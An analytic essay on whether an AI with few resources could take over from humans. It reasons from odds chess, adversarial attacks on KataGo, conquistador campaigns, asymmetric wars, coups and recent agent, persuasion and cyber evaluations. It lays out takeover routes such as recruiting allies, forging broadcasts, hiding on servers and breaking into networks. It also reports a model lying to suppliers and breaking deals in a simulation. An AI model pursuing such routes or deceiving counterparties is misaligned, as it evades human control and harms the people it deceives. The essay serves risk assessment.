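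Trades are one reason the effect is so large. A player with 39 points of material against 36 has a modest advantage. If each side loses 30 points in even trades, the remaining material is 9 points against 6, and the larger army is 50% bigger. Lanchester's square law describes a similar process in battle. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum discussion of Leela's matches against grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, notes that the engine avoids trades unless forced, even when a trade would be objectively the strongest move.

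### Planning for an opponent who makes mistakes

More calculation can make a handicapped program play worse. Programs like Leela search a branching tree of moves and replies. The usual method spends more of the search on the replies that turn out best for the opponent, so the longer the search runs, the closer those replies get to perfect play. A side without its queen loses to a perfect opponent whatever it does, so the search gives the program little reason to choose a move that sets a trap.

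Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested a different method. After a fixed number of looks at a position where the opponent is to move, the program stops refining the imagined reply. From then on it draws replies at random, in the proportions it had reached at that point. It keeps improving its own moves, but its imagined opponent still makes mistakes. Joshi ran both methods without a queen against a fixed opponent:

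| Positions examined per move | Wins with usual search | Wins with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Leela's odds programs gained about 150 rating points against humans online after adopting it. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that when playing at odds, creating and keeping tension matters more than finding the best moves, even if this means giving up a few more pawns.

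Part of the skill that makes up for a missing queen is predicting opponents' mistakes. An AI that calculated very well but misread people might play like a conventional chess search and lose from positions that a better judge of people could save.

### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A weaker player may put extra stones on the board before the game begins. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, started with two extra stones against KataGo, a leading open-source program. He lost the first game and won the next two. In *go lives*, Lantz calls two stones a slight advantage, worth roughly one extra move at the start.

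Shin also had far more time, with five hours a game against KataGo's 20 seconds a move, according to Live in the Future. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers chose the stones and the extra time together to make the chances roughly equal. Three games are too few to show whether they succeeded. If KataGo had a 70 per cent chance of winning each game, Shin would still have about a 22 per cent chance of winning at least two of the three.

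Special training may let a Go program give a larger handicap. *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, a forum thread, discusses another exhibition, in which professionals lost two games with five handicap stones and won one with four. One spectator thought the program had learned trick moves from human games, and that professionals used to large handicaps would beat it by playing solidly. A few exhibition games are weak evidence, but the spectator's suspicion fits what happened in chess.

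### Beating a superhuman program by playing badly

In all these games, the better player had the handicap. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for a way to win with less skill. They trained an adversary program against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own side of the games, so it was learning to beat KataGo specifically.

When KataGo played without looking ahead, the first adversary could get it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second adversary. It built a small group of stones, got KataGo to surround the group with a ring, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late. The second adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games, although KataGo was examining about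 4,000 positions a move, enough to be far stronger than any human.

Human amateurs can beat this adversary, even though it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Elo ratings cannot describe this cycle, because they rank all players on a single scale.

In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. A system can therefore be superhuman on average and still be badly overconfident in positions unlike those it trained on.

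One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A professional with nine extra stones would beat practically anyone, so Pelrine defeated a superhuman opponent despite having less general skill and a far worse start.

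Computers were important in finding the weakness. As far as Wang and colleagues know, people had used KataGo since 2019 without discovering it. Training the second adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position they chose. A human could then learn the attack from game records, and others used it against several programs.

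### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, it won 47 per cent of 400 games with a variation on the same attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined this repair and two others. For one, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to see whether the original design was at fault. Newly trained attackers beat all three defenders, even when the defenders examined about 65,000 positions a move.

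| Repair | Wins for a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice on selected positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The repairs did help. Another attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power of the nine-round defender, won 81 per cent of games when that defender examined about 500 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it examined about 4,000. Defending against any one known attack also took little computing power. But each defender had learned to resist particular versions of the attack, and it failed against others that a human would find no harder to stop. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be an easy case, because the rules allow few moves and the programs are far better than people. They suggest that training against a much larger variety of attacks might eventually work.

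### What carries over to a conflict with an AI

These results support both sides of the argument. Humans might beat a cleverer AI by finding a blind spot in it, and an AI with few resources might find one in human institutions. Whoever can practise on a copy of the opponent is more likely to find a blind spot. Developers with a copy of an AI can test it in thousands of invented situations. An AI could do the same with widely used software, but it couldn't rehearse a plan against a copy of a government.

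Practice also explains some of the human success at odds. Xiong, who had a losing score on his first day, credited his success to preparing with many one-minute games against the version without a queen. Blass, in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, complained that the queen-odds program was too easy to prepare for because it seemed to repeat its opening moves. People facing an unfamiliar AI would be closer to Xiong's position on his first day.

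Leela's skill also came from practice. By June 2024 it had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself, each with a clear result and no penalty for losing. An AI couldn't practice taking over a country this way. It could learn parts of the task from ordinary work or simulations, but feedback on how real people react to a plan would be slow and ambiguous, and some good plans would fail by chance.

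Both chess players see the whole board and must follow the same rules. In a real conflict, an AI could hide, attack something its opponents had forgotten to guard, or pay someone to help. Having more possible moves generally gives a skilled player more ways to make up for missing material. Humans would have the same freedom, and could disconnect machines, call in experts or change the rules. They could also get help from others, whereas a chess player facing Leela has to win alone. Games such as Diplomacy, in which players form alliances, are closer to this situation.

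The effect of speed probably carries over best from games to other conflicts, since people need time to notice a trap in any contest. Playing without a rook, Leela was a fair opponent for an international master in slower games, but it took three-quarters of the points from the world's best players only because they had to move faster. If humans could slow a conflict down, for example by cutting network connections while they worked out what had happened, they would gain more from the delay than an AI already thinking at full speed would.

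A player can also win a match despite losing some games. Benjamin lost his fifth game because of an oversight and still won overall. Leela's five losses in 31 games in Jerusalem were acceptable, but an AI with only one chance to attack would have to take a risk of that size seriously. So would humans, if losing once meant losing control for good.

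## Historical cases of small forces against large ones

Unlike chess pieces, soldiers and officials can change sides. In the best-known cases of a small force taking over a large state, most of the winners' soldiers came from the region they were conquering.

### The conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three early sixteenth-century campaigns to argue that an AI starting with a tiny share of the world's resources could take over with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents.

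Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and governed through him. When the inhabitants rebelled in 1520, the Spaniards fought their way out at night and lost many men. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and started a general uprising. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders.

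Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532. He told the emperor Atahualpa that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting and then gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He set out to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

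Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then gone home, even though they knew the country far better. He suggests that the Europeans also had more experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Atahualpa's advisers had never dealt with anyone like Pizarro, and they misjudged what he would dare to do.

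The final battle for Tenochtitlan was between two large armies, not a small force and a large one. The attacking army may have been as large as the defending one, so even Lanchester's square law would not have ruled out its victory. Only about 1 per cent of the attackers, or a thousand men, were Spanish, and a Tlaxcalan might have seen the conflict as a local war that his city won with the help of foreign specialists.

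It is harder to explain how the Spanish ended up in charge. They broke their treaties with their allies, but their position also improved over time, as epidemics killed so many Indigenous people that the survivors could not compete with the settlers arriving from Europe. In Peru, the Spanish did not gain full control until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

Several readers of the post thought it gave too little weight to disease, which Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* treats as a main cause of the European conquests. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage, that it struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. The chronology supports him, but an epidemic can weaken a state by killing its leaders. Smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor within months, and an earlier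 epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which led to a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo allows that the conquests might show only that a moderate advantage can be enough for a tiny group when a region is already in chaos.

He also says that the conquests succeeded more or less without support from home. Spain and Portugal committed far less than their full strength, but Cortés did gain a second army when the governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. His claim to speak for a great king may also have got him his first audience with Moctezuma.

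The post's most doubtful claim is that the conquistadors had few failures. It holds for the expeditions against the Aztec and Inca empires, but many others failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the army sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them reached Mexico alive. Hernando de Soto led about 600 men through what is now the southern United States from 1539. He and roughly half his men died, and the expedition conquered nothing. Neither leader found an emperor whose capture would have given him control of a whole country. Albuquerque also fell short of his plan, failing to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513.

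Historians disagree about how much the leaders' skill mattered. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) puts more weight on disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons than on exceptional leadership. Restall argues that Cortés mostly followed routines that Spaniards had developed in the Caribbean, which fits the idea that experience mattered but suggests that genius mattered less. There are also reasons to be cautious about the surviving accounts. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, points out that Spanish writers presented conquest as a just war and portrayed the local people as childlike. Cortés was in Mexico illegally and had to justify himself to his king, so he had good reason to make his plans look cleverer than they were. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had since read history books on the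 subject and had not changed his overall opinion.

### Wars that the weaker side outlasts

Three famous conquests cannot show how often weak forces win. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) examines about 170 unequal wars between 1800 and 1998, each averaging at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. It measures each side's power as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's figure because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere. A war counts as unequal if the stronger side's figure is still at least five times the weaker side's.

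This inequality is less extreme than it sounds, because the measure multiplies population by the number of soldiers. A state with 3.2 times as many of each as its enemy would qualify. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, against 19 million and 256,000 for North Vietnam, which made it about 50 times as powerful by this measure, even after halving. If humans had 99 times as much of both as an AI did, the ratio would be 9,801 to 1 before halving, which few of these wars can have approached.

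The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of the wars between unequal sides that Arreguín-Toft studied. Its success rate rose from roughly one war in eight in the first half of the nineteenth century to about half after 1950. But he counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so in some of these victories the weaker side only avoided losing.

He explains the results by how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one tries to break the enemy's will to fight. When both sides fight pitched battles, the stronger army usually wins quickly because nothing offsets its advantage. But if the weaker side turns to guerrilla warfare, the invading army can't find anyone to destroy, and the war drags on until people in the invader's country demand an end to it. Bombing civilians also tends to fail against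 a conventional defence, because it stiffens resistance.

Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population that will feed and inform them, so brutality is more effective against them. In the Caucasus, Chechen fighters attacked Russian columns and then hid in beech forests. The Russians eventually cut down so many trees that they could bring up heavy artillery, and by 1859 they had destroyed the mountain strongholds.

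The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, and the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which their strategies differed. Wars with mismatched strategies lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years rather than 2.7. In Vietnam, American troops were so good at destroying regular units in open battle that North Vietnam moved more of its resources into the guerrilla war before the United States withdrew in 1973.

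Although the difference in win rates is large, mismatched strategies do not explain most of the weaker side's victories. The weaker side won about 14 of the roughly 22 wars with mismatched strategies, and about 36 of the rest. Mismatched strategies also explain little of the trend. The last column below shows how often the weaker side would have won in each period if its chances had depended only on whether the strategies matched.

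| Period | Wars | Share with mismatched strategies | Expected wins for the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 5.9% | 26% |
| 1850–1899 | 69 | 10.1% | 28% |
| 1900–1949 | 31 | 16.1% | 30% |
| 1950–1998 | 36 | 22.2% | 33% |

The actual increase was several times larger, so something else must have changed. Arreguín-Toft discusses candidates such as the spread of modern small arms and the growth of nationalism, which made people more willing to die for self-rule. He also discusses Andrew Mack's argument that big countries lose small wars because they have less at stake. The United States stood to lose an ally in Vietnam, while North Vietnam was fighting for its whole future. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as Britain did in South Africa in 1899.

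Whichever explanation is right, most of these weaker sides only had to make a stronger one give up and go home. An AI that wanted to survive on hidden servers might win in a similar way, if people gave up looking for it. An AI attempting a takeover would have to make people give up control of their own countries, and those people would have nowhere else to go. Guerrillas have sometimes taken power, as Mao's did in China, but by then he had a mass movement and a large regular army.

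An attacker also needs to judge its chances well. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the states that started large wars won 55 per cent of them between 1815 and 1991, but only 43 per cent of those since 1900 and 33 per cent of those since 1945, so governments have become either worse at judging their chances or less lucky. Most of these wars were not started by weak states against strong ones, but even governments with armies and intelligence services often started wars they lost.

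### Coups

Coup plotters usually want to take power, and often a few dozen people try to take over a country of millions. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Of 457 attempts, 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded.

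That success rate is high for such small groups, but it leaves out everyone who gave up or was caught before making an attempt. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because they are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, includes known conspiracies. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The plotters succeeded in 54 per cent of attempts, but in only 41 per cent of all recorded cases. The true figure must be lower still, since many conspiracies fall apart without anyone finding out.

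Coups have become less frequent since the 1960s. *Global instances of coups* lists 12 successful coups in 1963, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that later versions of the dataset record 245 from 1950 to 2024. Powell and Thyne added a new attempt in Niger in August 2026 and expect to revise the data substantially, so these totals may change.

Such small groups can win because most of the army doesn't fight. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, explains in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Most officers care less about who governs than about being on the winning side and not having to shoot other soldiers. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won.

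Suppose a hundred commanders will each join a coup if they think it has a better than even chance of succeeding. If they all put its chance at 30 per cent, nobody joins and it fails. If a broadcast persuades them all that its chance is 60 per cent, they all join and it succeeds, even though the plotters have the same few soldiers of their own. Plotters often go to the radio or television station first because each commander who hears a broadcast knows that the others have heard it too.

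A coup attempt in Benin in December 2025 shows how quickly a small force can lose once soldiers stop expecting it to win. According to Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, about a dozen plotters in this country of 14.8 million people broadcast from the national television station, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage. The government then asked its neighbours for help. Nigeria sent fighter jets, and the regional bloc ECOWAS sent troops. Undecided soldiers concluded that the government would win, and the plotters were left with almost no support.

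Coup plotters are usually insiders, though. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) report in *Coup leaders* that soldiers lead most coups, and that high-ranking officers are the largest group among the leaders. A general starts with troops who are used to obeying him and a good idea of which colleagues dislike the president. Senior plotters also succeed more often than junior ones, because other officers find it easier to believe that a general has won. A civilian with as many followers but no position in the state would have far less than an even chance of success.

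### When the stronger side doesn't win

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it kept a large lead in the means to deliver them for several more years. Both sides knew the lead would be brief, since Soviet spies were passing on American secrets. Yet according to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, preventive war never went beyond a strategy exercise. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union helped install communist governments across eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

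The United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union early in the Cold War partly for practical reasons. It had only about 50 atomic bombs in the middle of 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in reply. The expected death toll also deterred Eisenhower, but it might not deter an AI. People who could still easily shut down a weak AI might hesitate, as the Americans did, until it had become too strong.

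Another difference is that a government can threaten to use its bombs without dropping any, while a weak AI would probably have mostly covert capabilities, which it could not safely reveal to get a better deal. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities from covert ones, such as a hidden swarm of drones, which rivals could neutralise as soon as they learned of them.

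In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski uses Australia's 1932 campaign against emus to argue that being far more intelligent than an opponent does not guarantee victory. The army sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were damaging wheat farms. The birds scattered into small groups and were hard to hit, and the army gave up after several weeks. By the commander's count, his men had used nearly ten thousand rounds to kill fewer than a thousand birds out of about 20,000.

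The emu example is partly fair, because humans scattered across a planet would also be hard for an AI to kill. But the army sent only two machine guns, and no human's survival was at stake. Australians did better with bounties, which farmers and hunters claimed on over 50,000 emus in six months of 1934. Emus survived and still got some of the wheat, but humans kept control of Australia. Similarly, an AI that left people alive with some resources but no say in how they were governed would have taken over.

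### Which shortage mattered most

In these cases, a lack of allies hurt small forces much more than a lack of resources. Cortés lost most of his resources in 1520, and without his Tlaxcalan allies he would probably have lost the rest. Guerrillas without a friendly population have nobody to feed them or warn them of an attack. The plotters in Benin had a television station and two valuable hostages, but they failed when no other soldiers joined them. These cases are fairly good evidence that an AI would lose if nobody helped it, but much weaker evidence that it would lose just because it had few resources.

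The importance of strategic skill is harder to judge, because people tend to infer skill from the result. Cortés's kidnapping of Moctezuma looks brilliant because Cortés survived, but it would look reckless if the Aztecs had killed him that week. In the conquests and coups, skill seems to have helped mainly in gaining allies, by working out who resented whom and what each expected to happen. A weak side with poor judgement would be bad at this, so it would have trouble making up for what else it lacked.

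An AI resembles the conquistadors in some ways. It could offer a faction something nobody else could, such as skill at hacking or weapons design. It would also know far more about its opponents than Cortés did, having learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But people have worried about AI takeover for decades, whereas Atahualpa had no reason to expect a kidnapping. Anyone an AI invited to join it could also read about what the Spanish did to their allies.

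An AI hiding on rented machines would be more like a guerrilla force. The closest equivalent of felling the Chechen forests would be shutting down large parts of the internet, which would also do humans great harm. Humans might still do it, because they would have much more at stake than the Americans had in Vietnam.

The comparison with coups depends on what access people have given the AI. A system that handled a government's messages or directed its drones would start inside the state, as a general does. It might forge a broadcast to persuade everyone that the coup had succeeded, and it would need fewer soldiers to obey if machines did more of the fighting. But officers who join a coup usually expect to keep their jobs under the new ruler, and they would have little reason to expect this from an AI, so it would do better with a human leader to represent it. Kokotajlo imagines a war between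 two groups of humans in which the group with AI advisers wins. By the end, the advisers are the real rulers, and obedient humans put down anyone who rebels.

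## Experiments with AI agents that bargain, persuade and gather resources

Cortés and the successful coup plotters had to work out what other people wanted and notice when someone was deceiving them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has tested a modest version of these skills by putting one of its models in charge of a shop.

### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a modified Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves. In the first phase, made public in June 2025, it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop lost money, and employees goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual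 goods, but Anthropic concluded that it would not hire it.

By December 2025 Claudius had moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and loss-making weeks had become rare. The business had also opened in New York and London. But Anthropic had also given Claudius ways to see what it had paid for each item, collect payment before placing an order and compare suppliers on their own websites. One of the most effective changes was an instruction to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

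Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. However, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. AIs built on the same model may be poor critics of each other's plans, just as they would tend to make the same errors about when to attack.

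Employees could still fool both of them. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one person claimed that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it without any evidence. The same person then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested it. Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and the organisers had to step in. The two AIs were also ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at 10 dollars an hour, below California's minimum wage. It dropped both plans as soon as other employees objected.

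Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. An AI that saw people as opponents might be less generous. But it would still need to tell true reports from false ones, and Claudius accepted an election result on one person's word.

### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shop, also runs a simulated version of the business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent operates a vending machine for a simulated year, managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. A model's score is its average over five runs.

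In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 compete by running simulated vending machines on the same busy street. The models could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also lied to suppliers and, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals did.

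About a year after employees talked Claudius, a Claude model running a shop, into selling at a loss, another Claude model, Opus 5, was making money by deceiving its competitors. This is some evidence that Claudius's naivety was a temporary weakness, although Claudius faced people who spent months looking for ways to trick it, while Opus 5 faced two other AIs. Price-fixing is also illegal in the United States, so a real company that behaved like Opus 5 would have had to deal with lawyers and regulators as well as angry rivals.

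The result also matters for the idea of paying early AIs to cooperate. A developer who wanted to pay an AI to promise not to attempt a takeover would have some reason to worry about a model that broke agreements when doing so was profitable. But Opus 5 may have treated the simulation as a game in which bluffing was acceptable, and it might behave differently if it thought the deal was real.

### Allies who are also rivals

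The board game Diplomacy tests whether a player can get help from people who also want to win. Seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nobody has to keep a promise. A player with no allies usually loses territory to neighbours who have agreed to attack together.

In 2022 Meta's program CICERO played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. CICERO combined a language model with a separate planner that predicted the other players' moves. The result showed that a machine could manage alliances under fixed rules, but not that a general-purpose AI could, because Meta had designed CICERO only for Diplomacy.

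### Winning people over

General-purpose models have since become better than expert humans at changing a stranger's mind in a text conversation, which is one part of gaining allies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with 294 human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change that followed a chat about something unrelated to politics.

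| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's view |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to 1,000 pounds. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours using a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching improved their results by only about one point, which could have been chance.

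The AI's main advantage was that it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Speed had a similar effect in chess, where Leela could give grandmasters a much larger handicap when they had little time to think. People who knew they were dealing with a hostile AI could reduce its advantage by insisting on a few short messages a day.

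People would be less able to protect themselves by spotting lies. Participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Earlier research also found that labelling a message as AI-written does not reduce its effect. But those labels did not warn readers that the AI meant them harm, and such a warning might make a much larger difference.

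Persuading someone to change an opinion is easier than persuading them to give something up. To test the second kind of persuasion, researchers compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers recruited from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After each conversation, the participant could give the charity any part of a one-pound bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude increased it by about 21 pence.

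These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

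How much the fading matters depends on what an AI needs its allies to do. A coup plotter has to convince officers for only a day or two that the coup will succeed, so an effect that later fades would be enough. An AI hiding on someone's servers would have to keep that person on its side for years, while friends, journalists and the police gave reasons to report it. In the experiments, nobody argued against the AI during the conversation, and the participants had volunteered and risked at most a pound.

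An AI might only need to find the few people who are already sympathetic, rather than persuade the average person. If it contacts a million people and one in ten thousand agrees to help, it gains a hundred helpers. But if one in a thousand reports the conversation, the authorities will receive a thousand reports. An AI with good judgement would approach fewer people and choose them more carefully, while one as credulous as Claudius might accept help from police officers posing as sympathisers.

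### Money and computing power

A capable AI with few resources could try to earn more. In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, considered whether escaped AIs could make money, acquire computing power and multiply. It found no decisive barrier to their becoming numerous, but the analysis assumed abilities that models did not yet have.

Tests of actual models cover parts of the process. Among other abilities, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a simplified form of self-replication, in which an AI copies itself across computers. It also reports that models went from completing fewer than 5 per cent of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to more than 40 per cent. Models from 2026 have completed much longer tasks, including some in AISI's tests of attacks on computer networks.

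Earning real money has proved harder than earning it in a simulation. Claudius had a rent-free site, and people delivered its stock and rescued it from its worst decisions, which is help a rogue AI could not count on. Anthropic withheld access to a payment system, so Claudius had to consult a human before buying anything.

An AI with little money may still be able to afford attacks on computers. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one attempt at a simulated network attack designed by AISI cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.5 and 46 dollars with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 performed about as well and is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost 1.19 dollars.

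### Attacks on networks that nobody defended

An AI that could take over other people's computers might not need to rent any. In 2025, AI agents were competitive with human hackers at solving security puzzles. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes a contest, organised by Palisade Research, in which four AI teams solved 19 of 20 puzzles and beat most of the roughly 150 human teams. In a second contest, which attracted nearly 18,000 people, the best AI team solved 20 of 62 puzzles and came 859th.

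Newer models have done better. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved 73 per cent of expert-level puzzles. No model had succeeded at that level before April 2025. The evaluation also included "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

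Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower. In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times.

AISI acknowledges that neither simulated network had active defenders or defensive software, and that models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI expressed the same reservations about its tests of open-weight models in July.

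### A better-protected network

AISI then built a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had expected the test to last longer. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI staff had spent five months preparing the test, and a model solved it the first time they used it.

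In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, plus one that an unrelated fault cut short. The results are impressive but don't show that the models never fail, since a model with a 78 per cent success rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

The newer model was also faster and cheaper, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The $11,182 that Opus 5 made from vending machines would have paid for about 66 runs at the lower price if the money had been real.

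Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no human or AI security team was watching for intruders. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons. The models ran without the safeguards that would normally make them refuse such a task.

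An attack's length would matter much more if a security team were defending the network. Suppose the team had a 10 per cent chance each hour of noticing the intruder and stopping it. An attack of 15.4 hours would then have about a 20 per cent chance of finishing, and one of 42.6 hours about a 1 per cent chance. Two models with nearly the same score on an undefended network could therefore have very different chances on a defended one. A model that knew it had opponents might also act more cautiously, which would make it harder to notice but slower.

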